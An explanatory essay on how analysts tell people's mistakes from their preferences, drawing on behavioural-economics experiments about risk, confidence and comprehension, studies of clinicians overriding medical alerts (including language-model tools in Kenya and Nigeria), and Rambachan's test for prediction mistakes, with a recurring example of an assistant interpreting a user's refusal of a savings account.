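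Köszegi and Rabin accept that choices alone can't confirm such assumptions, but argue that ordinary revealed-preference analysis needs them too. No choice could refute the theory that someone who always picks cake over a painful death would be happier if the death were imposed on them. Economists reject that theory because it is absurd, and Köszegi and Rabin think they should also reject the theory that someone has a taste for losing bets.

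An assistant could use bets to test whether a user is procrastinating. It might pay the user $1 for correctly predicting whether they will accept next month's offer. A user who keeps predicting that they will accept, and keeps declining, has a false belief about their own behaviour. The test works best when the user's behaviour is consistent. Someone who accepts one offer in four might bet on accepting to give themselves an extra reason to do it. Bets about whether a bank will fail are also hard to interpret if the user has money in it, because the user would need the winnings more if it failed.

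Even when someone has clearly made a mistake, it may be unclear which of their choices to respect. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic and then asks for it during labour. If she underestimated the pain, her later choice is the better guide, but if she lost her resolve, the earlier one is. Similarly, a user who wrongly predicts that they will accept the 4% account may lack self-control, or may have underestimated how much they hate paperwork. In the first case the assistant should help the user keep to the plan, but in the second the user may be right to drop it.

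### Misunderstandings, dominated options and reversals

Usually nobody has placed a bet, so analysts have to look for signs of error in the choice itself. The sign they use most is a factual misunderstanding, such as thinking the 4% account would earn only $40 a year.

Another sign is the choice of a *dominated* option, one that is worse than an alternative in some respect and better in none. The British savers who ignored a better-paying but otherwise identical account at their own bank came close to this. The user who refuses a 4% account at an unfamiliar bank has not chosen a dominated option, because the accounts differ in other ways, some of which may matter to the user. To use dominance as a sign, the assistant would have to find a better-paying account that matched the old one in every other respect the user cares about, which requires already knowing a lot about the user's preferences.

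A third kind of evidence is that the user's choice reverses after an irrelevant change. Suppose the user declines an offer to "earn $400 a year" but accepts one to "stop losing $400 a year". The wording clearly affected at least one answer, but the assistant can't tell which answer to set aside without evidence that one wording misled the user.

Reversals are also common when a choice is difficult. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, reanalysed 948 problems in which people chose between a lottery and a sure payment, making the same choice five times in a row. More people changed their minds at least once when the lottery's payouts varied more widely (a correlation of 0.53). Some may have made errors, and others may have found the two options about equally good. A user who accepts one offer and declines an identical one may therefore have no strong preference,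 in which case the assistant would do little harm either way.

### What informed experts choose for themselves

If people who know a product well avoid paying extra for it, perhaps everyone else pays extra by mistake. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* using headache remedies, which shops also sell as cheaper store brands with the same active ingredient. The average shopper bought the national brand 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists. National brands' share of spending on staples such as salt and sugar was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar people who weren't chefs. The study attributed a sizeable share of the extra price of branded health products to misinformation and related mistakes, but a much smaller share for most food and drink.

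The rival explanation is that pharmacists and other shoppers have different preferences. A familiar packet may reassure a shopper with a headache, and the reassurance may even make the pill work better. Pharmacists handle store brands every day and may no longer need that reassurance. If so, a shopper who buys the brand is paying for a real benefit. The study compared shoppers with different levels of knowledge, and the results make it likely that knowledge explains part of the gap. But they can't show that an uninformed shopper would have a pharmacist's tastes after learning the facts.

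Even if knowledge explained the whole gap, the comparison would not show which purchases were mistakes. Average shoppers chose the national brand in 26 of every 100 purchases. With a pharmacist's knowledge, they would still have chosen it in 9 of those 26, so the other 17 would be mistakes.

An assistant could look up where financial advisers keep their own spare cash. If nearly all earn 4% on it, the assistant has a good reason to raise the subject, and perhaps to suspect that many users who decline have misunderstood something. But an adviser may have other savings for emergencies, and a user whose only savings are this $10,000 may have good reason to want instant access.

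### Testing the signs where there is a right answer

To measure how often a sign is wrong, researchers need choices they can judge right or wrong without using it. Bernheim and colleagues created such choices in seven experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

The main experiment had 999 participants, who each made 20 choices. In a typical risky task, they chose between $14 for sure and a 50% chance of $30. The sure payment was $1 more than the lottery's average payout in half the risky tasks and $1 less in the other half, so someone who cared only about average winnings would take the sure payment half the time. Participants took it about three-quarters of the time. Economists call this reluctance to gamble over a few dollars *small-stakes risk aversion*.

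Participants also showed the *common ratio effect*. When the researchers divided the chance of winning each prize by five, so that the $14 was no longer certain, they chose the safer option less often. The standard theory of choice under risk implies that this change shouldn't affect which option people choose. Economists disagree about whether either pattern is a mistake.

The risk-free tasks looked similar, but every ticket in a given bag paid the same amount. Participants might choose between $14 and "0.5 × $30", which is $15 for certain. Anyone who chose the $14 had made an error. (This assumes only that people prefer more money to less.)

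#### What comprehension checks missed

One group filled in a table before each choice, stating the chance of drawing each ticket and what it paid. In the risky tasks, 11% of tables contained an error. People took the sure payment 75% of the time when their table was correct and 67% of the time when it was wrong. Excluding the choices with incorrect tables therefore made risk aversion look slightly stronger, and the check gave no reason to call risk aversion a mistake.

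In the risk-free tasks, participants chose the smaller amount 11% of the time, and the check missed about a quarter of those errors because the participant's table was perfect. These tasks were an easy test of the check, since someone with a correct table only had to see which of two fixed amounts was larger. Some participants may not have trusted their own arithmetic. When only one option required calculation, 68% of those who erred despite a perfect table chose the other option.

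Bernheim and colleagues expect comprehension checks to miss even more errors in risky choices, where people have more to work out. They found 1,614 cases in which someone chose twice between a lottery and a sure payment, once when the lottery was worth $1 less than the payment on average and once when it was worth $1 more. In 6% of these cases, the person took the lottery only when it was worth less. The check flagged only a quarter of these reversals, although some may have occurred because people were nearly indifferent between the options.

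Adding questions to a comprehension test may catch more errors but also produce more false positives. For example, people need to know the average winnings only if they choose by them. Someone who doesn't care about the average can get that question wrong without having misunderstood anything that matters to them.

In the risk-free tasks, people with an incorrect table still made the right choice 65% of the time. So if the user wrongly thinks the interest is $40, the assistant should not treat the refusal as evidence of a preference, but it should not infer the opposite preference either. If the user answers every question correctly, the refusal is better evidence of a preference, but it could still rest on a belief that the assistant never asked about, such as that moving savings will hurt a mortgage application.

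#### Opposite verdicts on the same caution

Two newer methods are meant to catch errors that comprehension checks miss. In one, analysts ask people how confident they are in a choice and treat low confidence as a warning. In the other, *pattern matching*, analysts look for the same odd behaviour in similar tasks where it is definitely an error. If they find it, they attribute the behaviour in both tasks to the same fault.

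Bernheim and colleagues applied both methods to participants who filled in their tables only after making all their choices. Confidence was below 50 out of 100 for 11% of risky choices. People took the safer option in 43% of these low-confidence choices, compared with 78% of the rest, so the choices that look like errors by this method were more often for the riskier option. The common ratio effect was 19 percentage points among the more confident choices but reversed to −15 among the less confident ones.

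Pattern matching led to the opposite conclusion, that the cautious choices are the errors. When one amount was stated outright and the other needed a calculation, people chose the stated amount 64% of the time in the risk-free tasks, although it was larger only half the time. Those tasks also produced a counterpart to the common ratio effect, of 14 percentage points compared with 17 in the risky tasks. An assistant managing a user's investments would therefore discount the user's bold choices if it relied on confidence, and the cautious ones if it relied on pattern matching.

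### What people meant by low confidence

To learn why people had reported low confidence, Bernheim and colleagues ran another experiment with 600 people. Participants rated eight possible reasons from 1 to 7. Four reasons suggested that the person could have chosen better, such as not having understood the options or having used a risky mental shortcut. The other four, such as nearly tied options or an uncertain outcome, did not suggest this.

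In the risky tasks, a reason that suggested a possible error got the top rating for only 22% of the choices that people explained, while a reason of the other kind did so for 87%. (Ties take the total above 100%.) For half of these choices, the top reason was that the person couldn't know what they would get. This may be why the gambles looked like errors, since even a carefully chosen gamble has an uncertain outcome. In the risk-free tasks, reasons that suggested a possible error came top for 52% of the choices, so the same confidence score meant different things in different tasks. When another 349 people were asked a more precisely worded question, the figure for risky tasks rose only to 38%.

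Enke and Graeber, who have used confidence reports in much of their own research, dispute this interpretation. They repeated the survey with 206 people and asked those who said they couldn't know what they would get what they meant by that. Among people who gave this as their main reason, 74% said they meant that not knowing made them unsure which lottery they preferred. The others meant only that they didn't know how much money they would receive. Enke and Graeber conclude that most people had understood the confidence question, and that risk made the decision hard. They also object that the list of reasons left out the most natural one, that it is hard to work out which option you prefer.

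One of Bernheim and colleagues' results fits less well with this reply. When people chose between a lottery and a sure payment, about 50% of those who took the lottery were less than fully confident mainly because the outcome was uncertain, compared with 26% of those who took the sure payment. Both groups faced the same kind of decision, so if risk had merely made it hard to decide, one might expect the two figures to be closer. However, people who chose the lottery may also have found the decision harder.

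The two sides agree that low confidence alone doesn't reliably indicate a mistake, which is the point that matters most to an assistant. Enke and Graeber say that, as far as they know, nobody had proposed it as a general test for mistakes, although they admit that their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about this. They think low confidence can help show that a choice was a mistake when there is also independent evidence. In earlier work, they judged a common form of impatience about money to be a mistake because it went with low confidence and with inconsistent answers to repeated questions, because the same pattern appeared in similar calculations that involved no delay, and because it grew when the researchers made the choices more complex.

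If the user says they are only 40% sure about declining the 4% account, the assistant should ask why. "I don't understand when I can get the money back" is a good reason to set the refusal aside until the user has the facts, but "the bank might fail" or "it's about even" is not. Bernheim and colleagues think people's reports of not understanding their options may be a usable sign of a mistake, but doubt that people can reliably report subtler features of how they decide.

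### Complexity or confusion?

Bernheim and colleagues' pattern-matching test builds on *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024), which reached a much bolder conclusion. Oprea asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 held nothing. Under the lottery rule, participants received the contents of one box opened at random. Under the "mirror" rule, they received the average of all 100 boxes. For this set, that was $22.50 for certain, so valuing the mirror at any other amount was a mistake.

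People tend to undervalue a high chance of winning and overvalue a low one, and to do the opposite with losses. Economists usually attribute this to attitudes to risk, but Oprea found the pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors, which involved no risk, as in the lotteries. The tendency to give losses more weight than gains was about 80% as strong. People who misjudged the mirrors more also tended to value the lotteries further from their average winnings, with a correlation of 0.68. If attitudes to risk were the whole explanation, participants would have shown these patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% did.

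Oprea concluded that these patterns are largely mistakes and that policymakers shouldn't treat them as preferences. Oprea's explanation is that people find it hard to combine many possible payments into one value. If this is right, an assistant could disregard much of what people seem to reveal about their attitudes to risk.

Critics soon argued that many participants had misunderstood the mirrors. About 75% had made at least one error in the training questions, and the median participant among the rest valued the mirrors roughly correctly. *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (Oprea, 2025) answered that the pattern still appeared in these participants' average valuations, and that the median describes these data poorly. The research blog Data Colada separately objected that the original paper doesn't explain how complexity would produce this particular pattern.

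Bernheim and colleagues tested the confusion explanation directly. Pattern matching needs tasks that look alike, so people can easily mistake a risk-free task for a risky one. Someone who did so would apply their ordinary caution where it made no sense, and the resulting match would not show whether caution is a mistake when the risk is real. The researchers tried to reduce the confusion in several ways, including a red box stating that the task involved no risk. They also ran a version with 1,200 people that displayed the two kinds of task identically, as Oprea had.

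In the table, "safe choices" means taking the sure payment in a risky task, or the matching option in a risk-free task. The common ratio effect is in percentage points. Someone who always took the larger average payout would score 50% on safe choices and zero on the common ratio effect.

| Participants | Risky: safe choices | Risky: common ratio effect | Risk-free: safe choices | Risk-free: common ratio effect |
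|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled in tables after all choices | 76% | 17 | 64% | 14 |
| Filled in a table before each choice | 74% | 15 | 55% | 6 |
| Saw the red-box reminder | 77% | 14 | 56% | 8 |
| Oprea's display | 78% | 14 | 60% | 4 |
| Oprea's display with a reminder | 76% | 10 | 53% | 2 |
| Oprea's display, no comprehension errors | 81% | 16 | 49% | 0 |

People's caution in the risky tasks hardly changed, while similar behavior in the risk-free tasks faded as they understood those tasks better. The tables that people filled in before choosing also show a link between misunderstanding and caution. In 12% of risk-free tasks, people described at least one option as risky, and then made the safe choice 71% of the time. When they recognized that there was no risk, they made the safe choice 53% of the time.

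People who passed the comprehension questions showed slightly stronger patterns in the risky tasks than people who failed. Their patterns should have been weaker in those tasks too if, as Oprea had suggested, people who fail are inattentive and take the same shortcuts everywhere. In Bernheim and colleagues' main experiment, people who made errors in training went on to misread more of the real tasks despite receiving feedback. This is evidence against Oprea's argument that feedback during the training corrected people's misunderstandings.

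A little of the pattern remained even when people recognized that there was no risk, and doubts about arithmetic may explain some of it. In another experiment, 375 people got over 90% of calculations right. But when the second option paid more, they chose it 93% of the time if only the first option needed a calculation, and 84% if only the second did. People who avoid an option because they don't trust their arithmetic can seem to be avoiding risk, but that doesn't make caution about a real gamble a mistake.

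These results don't refute everything in Oprea's paper. Bernheim and colleagues studied simple choices between gains, so they didn't test whether the extra weight people give to losses is a mistake. Three-quarters of the participants who saw Oprea's display made at least one comprehension error, and the minority who made none may differ from the others in ways besides understanding. But the experiments show that two behaviours can match for reasons other than a shared error.

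An assistant could test whether the user misunderstands the savings account by posing a puzzle with the same arithmetic but no bank and no waiting. One jar holds $10,000, the other holds $10,000 × 1.04, and the assistant asks the user to pick the jar with more money. If the user picks the first, trouble with percentages might also explain why they refused the account. But the user may have mistaken the puzzle for another sales pitch and rejected it for the same reason as the account, such as distrust of the bank. The assistant should therefore ask how much the user thinks each jar holds. If the user says they hold the same amount, the assistant can correct that misunderstanding before offering the account again.

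## What overridden medical alerts show

Hospitals have large records of people turning down a computer's advice. A doctor's decision leaves notes and test results that other doctors can use to judge whether it was sensible, while the savings user's refusals leave little to examine.

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, a *clinical decision support* system checks the order against the patient's record and a set of rules. For example, if the drug leaves the body through the kidneys and the patient's kidneys work poorly, the system may show an alert suggesting a lower dose. Some alerts block the screen until the doctor responds, often by choosing a reason from a list. Others appear as text beside the order and don't require a response. A doctor who goes ahead with the original order has *overridden* the alert.

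Doctors can override an alert for different reasons and leave the same entry in the log. The override may be a mistake. The doctor may know something that isn't in the system, such as that the patient has taken the drug for years without trouble. The patient may have refused the alternative. Or the doctor may have seen so many pointless alerts that they no longer read them, which researchers call *alert fatigue*.

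### Equal override rates, opposite verdicts

*Overrides of Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Primary Care Clinics* (Slight, Nanji and colleagues, 2013) covers 157,483 medication alerts over three years in practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. Reviewers checked 600 of the overrides against patients' charts and judged 53% appropriate, so a system that treated every override as a mistake would have been wrong about half the time.

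The problem was much worse for kidney alerts than on average. Prescribers overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of kidney alerts, but the reviewers approved 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney overrides. So for every 100 alerts of each type, prescribers wrongly overrode about 6 allergy alerts and 69 kidney alerts.

Results from a 793-bed teaching hospital were similar. Over three years, doctors there overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate, though this share again varied greatly by alert type. The table lists these judgments alongside the outpatient override rates.

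| Reason for the alert | Outpatient alerts that prescribers overrode | Inpatient overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 29.8% | 98% |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 96.5% |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 2.2% |

A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude from the outpatient log that prescribers place similarly low value on allergy and kidney alerts. If a hospital tried to reduce interruptions by switching off the alerts that doctors usually override, it would switch off both kinds. It would lose little by dropping the allergy alerts, but doctors seem to need the most help with the prescriptions that trigger kidney alerts.

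Prescribers' stated reasons explain part of the difference. The most common reason they gave for overriding an allergy alert, in 53.9% of cases, was that the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. For drug interaction alerts, 47.9% of the reasons were "will monitor as recommended" and 17.8% were "will adjust dose as recommended". So in about two-thirds of the interaction overrides, prescribers said they would still prescribe the drug but take the recommended precaution. Some prescribers may have just clicked the most convenient reason on the list.

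Even doctors who override alerts unusually often may be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts, eight from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and classed 68.2% of the overrides as appropriate. The other 158 put patients at greater risk of specific harms, including serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction, in 34 cases and heart damage in 26. These figures count dangerous combinations, so they don't show how many patients were harmed.

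### When the alert is at fault

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* (Park, 2022) offers the most thorough defence of doctors who override alerts. Reviewers checked 382 alerts from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital, where alerts appear as text that doctors can ignore, against patients' full records. Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and the reviewers thought only 7.3% were relevant to the patient.

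| | Doctor overrode the alert | Doctor followed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 15 (mistake) | 13 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 (mistake) |

The reviewers couldn't decide whether the doctor had responded correctly in the remaining six cases. Overriding the alert was a mistake in 15 of 355 cases (4%), while following it was a mistake in 8 of 21 (38%). A system that learned to treat acceptance as good judgement and refusal as error would have misclassified most of these cases. Yet doctors also overrode more than half of the relevant alerts.

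This sample makes alerts look worse than they usually are. The researchers expected alerts that doctors often overrode to be less relevant, so they chose 20 of those. Their definition of relevance also required that the alert had helped the doctor, which makes an ignored alert less likely to count as relevant.

The review also found that the log overstated how often doctors accepted alerts. The log showed that doctors changed or dropped the order after the alert in 182 of the 382 cases, but in at least 155 of those they prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. The same team had earlier estimated an override rate of 61.9% from log data alone. Differences in the alerts studied and a new rule database may explain some of the gap between that estimate and the review's, but a learner that relied on the log would have counted many of these doctors as persuaded when they weren't.

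### Who decides what was appropriate

These studies all depend on reviewers, who can also be wrong. In Seoul, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse agreed on criteria for each alert, reviewed the cases separately and settled disagreements by discussion. Park reports their initial agreement using *kappa* (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

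Agreement between reviewers (kappa) was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded appropriately. If two reviewers each considered 6% of responses inappropriate, a kappa of 0.28 would mean they agreed on about 92% of cases, because both approved nearly every response. But when one identified a mistake, the other would agree only about a third of the time. An assistant trained on one reviewer's list of mistakes would learn to treat many responses as mistakes even though the other considers them appropriate.

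*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports much higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.93 for 300 overridden alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. A researcher applied written criteria to each patient's record, and a physician then reviewed each case. The high kappa shows that the reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong, since two assistants programmed to call every refusal of 4% interest a mistake would also agree every time.

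Reviewers are especially likely to miss patients' wishes. The Seoul reviewers looked up details such as age, weight, laboratory results and scans, which would rarely show that a patient had refused a drug or would accept more risk to avoid a side effect. If the doctor didn't record this, an override that followed the patient's wishes could look like carelessness.

Reviewers who have met the patient can reach different conclusions from those who have only read the notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and could revise it after reading feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Two academic doctors also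 rated both plans from the records for 59 patients, most of them chosen because the clinic doctor had seen serious problems or a large change between the plans.

The academic doctors found that the feedback reduced the share of plans with any error by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the clinic doctors found a reduction of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement seemed to involve patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics saw more benefit in the extra treatment that the model recommended. Abaluck and colleagues suggest two explanations. The academics, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risks better, in which case the clinic doctors were too dismissive of good advice. Or the clinic doctors may have been right to discount the advice, because they had learned from talking to the patients that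 aggressive treatment was unlikely to work for them.

### What doctors do after dismissing an alert

A doctor can dismiss an alert and still follow its advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined 1,243 alerts for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Each alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart, with an order for the proposed drug already ticked. The doctor had to accept, postpone or override the alert before continuing.

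Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Some commented that the patient had previously had a dangerous reaction to the drug, or had excellent readings at home. One wrote "Pt refuses", and another wrote "Never met him yet". The second doctor could hardly have known what the patient wanted, so that override is little evidence of how the doctor weighed the patient's interests.

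In the trial that produced these data, doctors who saw the alerts placed orders in line with the advice 49.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% for doctors whose alerts were hidden. Yet they signed only about a third of the orders they started from within the alert. Many probably followed the advice later, using the ordinary ordering screen. Similarly, a user might decline the assistant's offer to move $10,000 but then open the 4% account on the bank's website that evening. An assistant that recorded only the responses to its own offers would miss that the user had taken its advice.

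Doctors can also accept an alert by accident. The researchers found four cases in which doctors had apparently ordered a drug by mistake. One was discovered when a patient noticed that their medication list included a blood pressure drug they had never taken.

Doctors postponed another 14.6% of the alerts by choosing "remind me next visit", and in about a tenth of those cases they postponed again at the next visit. This looks like the savings user's procrastination, and is just as hard to interpret. The doctors may have had more urgent problems to deal with, but postponing also let them close the alert without giving a reason.

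### Measuring alert fatigue

If a doctor has stopped reading alerts, an override doesn't show what they think of the advice. Researchers often blame high override rates on this alert fatigue, but they rarely measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts, which measures a possible cause of fatigue rather than fatigue itself. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

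Ray and colleagues point out that fatigue should produce similar override rates for every type of alert, because a doctor who isn't reading can't tell a good alert from a bad one. The Harvard outpatient prescribers overrode 29.8% of duplicate-drug alerts and 85.0% of preferred-drug alerts, so by this standard they were paying some attention. But they could also have learned to recognize certain types of alert at a glance and dismiss them without reading the details. That would also produce different rates, and could explain why they overrode so many kidney alerts that deserved a response.

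The review proposes measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This is better than counting overrides because it distinguishes a doctor who ignores more alerts from one who has become better at spotting useless ones. Nobody has validated the measure yet, and someone must still judge which responses were appropriate.

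### Rejecting a language model's advice

Older systems apply fixed rules and miss much of what a doctor writes in the notes. Language models can read the notes, so clinicians might have fewer good reasons to reject their advice. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested this with AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones or red for serious ones. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but don't have to follow it.

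*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. For the other clinicians, the tool recorded its alerts without showing them.

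Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called "left in red", both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for a group whose alerts were silent. At first the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts resolved hardly any more problems than those who didn't. Slow software was delaying the alerts, and some clinicians filled in their notes after the patient had left to collect the medicine, so the unresolved alerts didn't show that clinicians had considered the advice and rejected it.

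Penda made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and told each of them how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer of the errors that would trigger a red alert, which suggests they were learning. But clinicians who know the clinic is ranking them may also follow advice they disagree with, and we can't tell from the rate alone how often this happened.

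Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits with an unresolved red alert about treatment, compared with 34% of visits where the final response was green. A red alert was a useful warning, but reviewers found no error in about a third of those visits. For decisions about diagnostic tests, error rates did not differ significantly by colour. These figures include silent alerts, so they measure how well the tool detects errors, not how often clinicians were wrong to reject its advice. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even after they had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

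The reviewers also agreed only weakly on whether an error had occurred, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. Two OpenAI models agreed with the doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with one another. Even so, a model used to judge the overrides might approve the same bad advice as the model that raised the alert.

Patients' preferences may explain some of the prescriptions that reviewers called errors. Among patients whom Penda contacted afterwards, 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were more satisfied when they got the medicine they felt they needed, whether or not they needed it. A clinician who overrides an alert about an unnecessary antibiotic may understand the advice and still prescribe the drug because the patient asked for it.

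#### Harm after unheeded alerts

Penda staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them from clinicians with the tool. In three of those seven, a red or yellow alert would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen it and acted on it. One of those three concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died. The tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because alerts were not yet displaying reliably.

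Three of the five reports from the other clinicians also involved problems that the silent tool had detected, including the death of a young adult with chest pain. No one had overridden an alert in those cases. Twelve reports are far too few to estimate how much harm overrides cause, but they show why a system needs to record whether an alert reached the clinician. Without that record, it could attribute a death caused by slow software to bad judgement.

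#### Following part of the advice

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of AI Consult with 103 Penda clinicians and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The difference was not significant after adjustment, though the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

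A panel of six experienced Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Of the 716 unjustified decisions, at least 484 came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice, since only 232 decisions were outright rejections. Most of these 484 had presumably followed only part of it. The result therefore doesn't show that clinicians who reject good advice are usually wrong. A system that recorded each response as either "accepted" or "overridden" would misclassify the clinicians who partly followed the advice, who were the largest group.

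In the Nigerian study, health workers' rejections were a poor guide to the quality of the advice. The language model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move the health worker's tests and prescriptions away from the clinic doctor's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. In 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care, and they reported a model error in only 0.5%. But reporting an error required a written explanation, and in a survey at the end, 56% agreed that the model sometimes made errors. An assistant that learned from these reactions would have become more confident but not more accurate.

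### Learning from an override

An override rate shows whether an alert changes what people do only when there is a comparison with people who didn't see it. The rate can also show which alerts to investigate. A kidney alert that doctors override 78% of the time needs attention, but only a review of the cases can establish whether the alert or the doctors need correcting.

A system could interpret individual overrides better if it recorded whether the alert was on screen before the decision, what reason the doctor gave, what the patient wanted, and what the doctor ordered over the next few days. These records would identify many doctors who never saw the advice, had better information, or followed it in another way. The stated reason would be only a clue, because busy doctors click through menus quickly.

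Some overrides would remain unexplained. Suppose a doctor reads a kidney alert, understands the risk, and keeps the higher dose because they consider the infection more dangerous. A reviewer who calls this inappropriate may have spotted an error in the doctor's estimate of the risks, or may just care more about the kidneys. To tell a mistake from a difference in priorities, researchers use statistical tests that also draw on patient outcomes.

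## Telling an expert's mistakes from an expert's priorities

Reviewers in the alert studies had to decide for themselves what good care required. Economists can avoid relying on reviewers' opinions when an expert makes many decisions that depend on a prediction, such as a judge releasing defendants who seem likely to return for trial or a doctor testing patients who may be having a heart attack. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test of whether any priorities, combined with any private information, could justify such an expert's pattern of choices. If none could, the expert is making systematic prediction mistakes.

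### Two patients and one threshold

Suppose a doctor tests a patient with a 2% risk of a heart attack and skips one with a 10% risk. A doctor who weighs the harm of both possible errors will test when

risk > cost of an unnecessary test / (cost of an unnecessary test + cost of a missed heart attack)

Doctors can reasonably disagree about how much worse it is to miss a heart attack than to order an unnecessary test. One who thinks it is 19 times as bad will test patients whose risk is above 5%, and one who thinks it is 99 times as bad will test those above 1%. But no single threshold explains why a doctor would test a patient with a 2% risk and not one with a 10% risk, because a 10% risk exceeds any threshold that a 2% risk does.

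The doctor could reply that the threshold depends on age. Suppose the 2% patient is 45 and the 10% patient is 80. The doctor may test younger patients when their risk is above 1% and older ones only when it is above 15%, because older patients tolerate invasive treatment less well. Or the doctor may have seen something at the bedside that the records didn't show. The 2% and 10% figures are averages for people with similar records. If the 2% patient was grey and sweating, and the 10% patient had pain only after heavy meals, their risks given everything the doctor knew might have been 20% and 1%.

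With only two patients, nobody can rule out the bedside explanation. With thousands, an analyst sometimes can. Accurate impressions help a doctor pick out the sicker members of a group, but they don't change how many people in the group have heart attacks. Suppose a hospital assigns patients to doctors more or less at random, and two doctors have these records:

| | Tested | Heart attacks found | Not tested |
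|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A, 1,000 patients with 2% average risk | 300 | 9 | 700 |
| Doctor A, 1,000 patients with 10% average risk | 400 | 54 | 600 |
| Doctor B, 1,000 patients with 10% average risk | 800 | 84 | 200 |

Only a test reveals a heart attack here, so the analyst doesn't know how many of Doctor A's 600 untested high-risk patients had one. But Doctor B found 84 among the same kind of patients, so Doctor A's high-risk group must also have contained about 84 or more. Doctor A found 54, which means that at least about 30 of the 600 untested patients, or 5%, had heart attacks that Doctor A missed.

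Among the low-risk patients whom Doctor A chose to test, 3% had heart attacks. If Doctor A judges risk accurately, some of those patients must have seemed to have a risk of 3% or less, so the threshold for testing is no higher than 3%. By the same reasoning, some of the untested high-risk patients must have seemed to have a risk of at least 5%, so the threshold is no lower than 5%, which contradicts the first result. Doctor A's bedside impressions can't explain the contradiction, because these figures count heart attacks among the patients Doctor A tested or skipped after seeing them.

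This argument would fail without Doctor B, because Doctor A might have recognized that all 600 untested patients were healthy, and no record would contradict that. It would also fail if Doctor B had been sent sicker patients. The test therefore needs experts who decide differently about comparable cases.

#### The assumption that makes it an error

The argument also assumes that Doctor A uses the same threshold for both groups. The difference between the groups can affect the doctor's estimate of risk, but not how much risk justifies a test. Economists call this an *exclusion restriction*. It is plausible if the groups differ only in their cholesterol. It is less plausible if the high-risk group has weak kidneys, because the definitive test involves injecting a dye that can cause kidney failure, so a doctor might require a higher risk before ordering it.

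In general, the analyst divides patients into categories, such as age bands, and lets the doctor's priorities differ freely between categories but not within them. Rambachan proves that some set of priorities and private information can justify the decisions exactly when, within every category,

highest minimum risk in any untested group ≤ lowest rate of heart attacks in any tested group

This is impossible for Doctor A, because it would require 5% to be no more than 3%. The proof assumes that the expert cares only about the two kinds of error, but can weigh them in any way.

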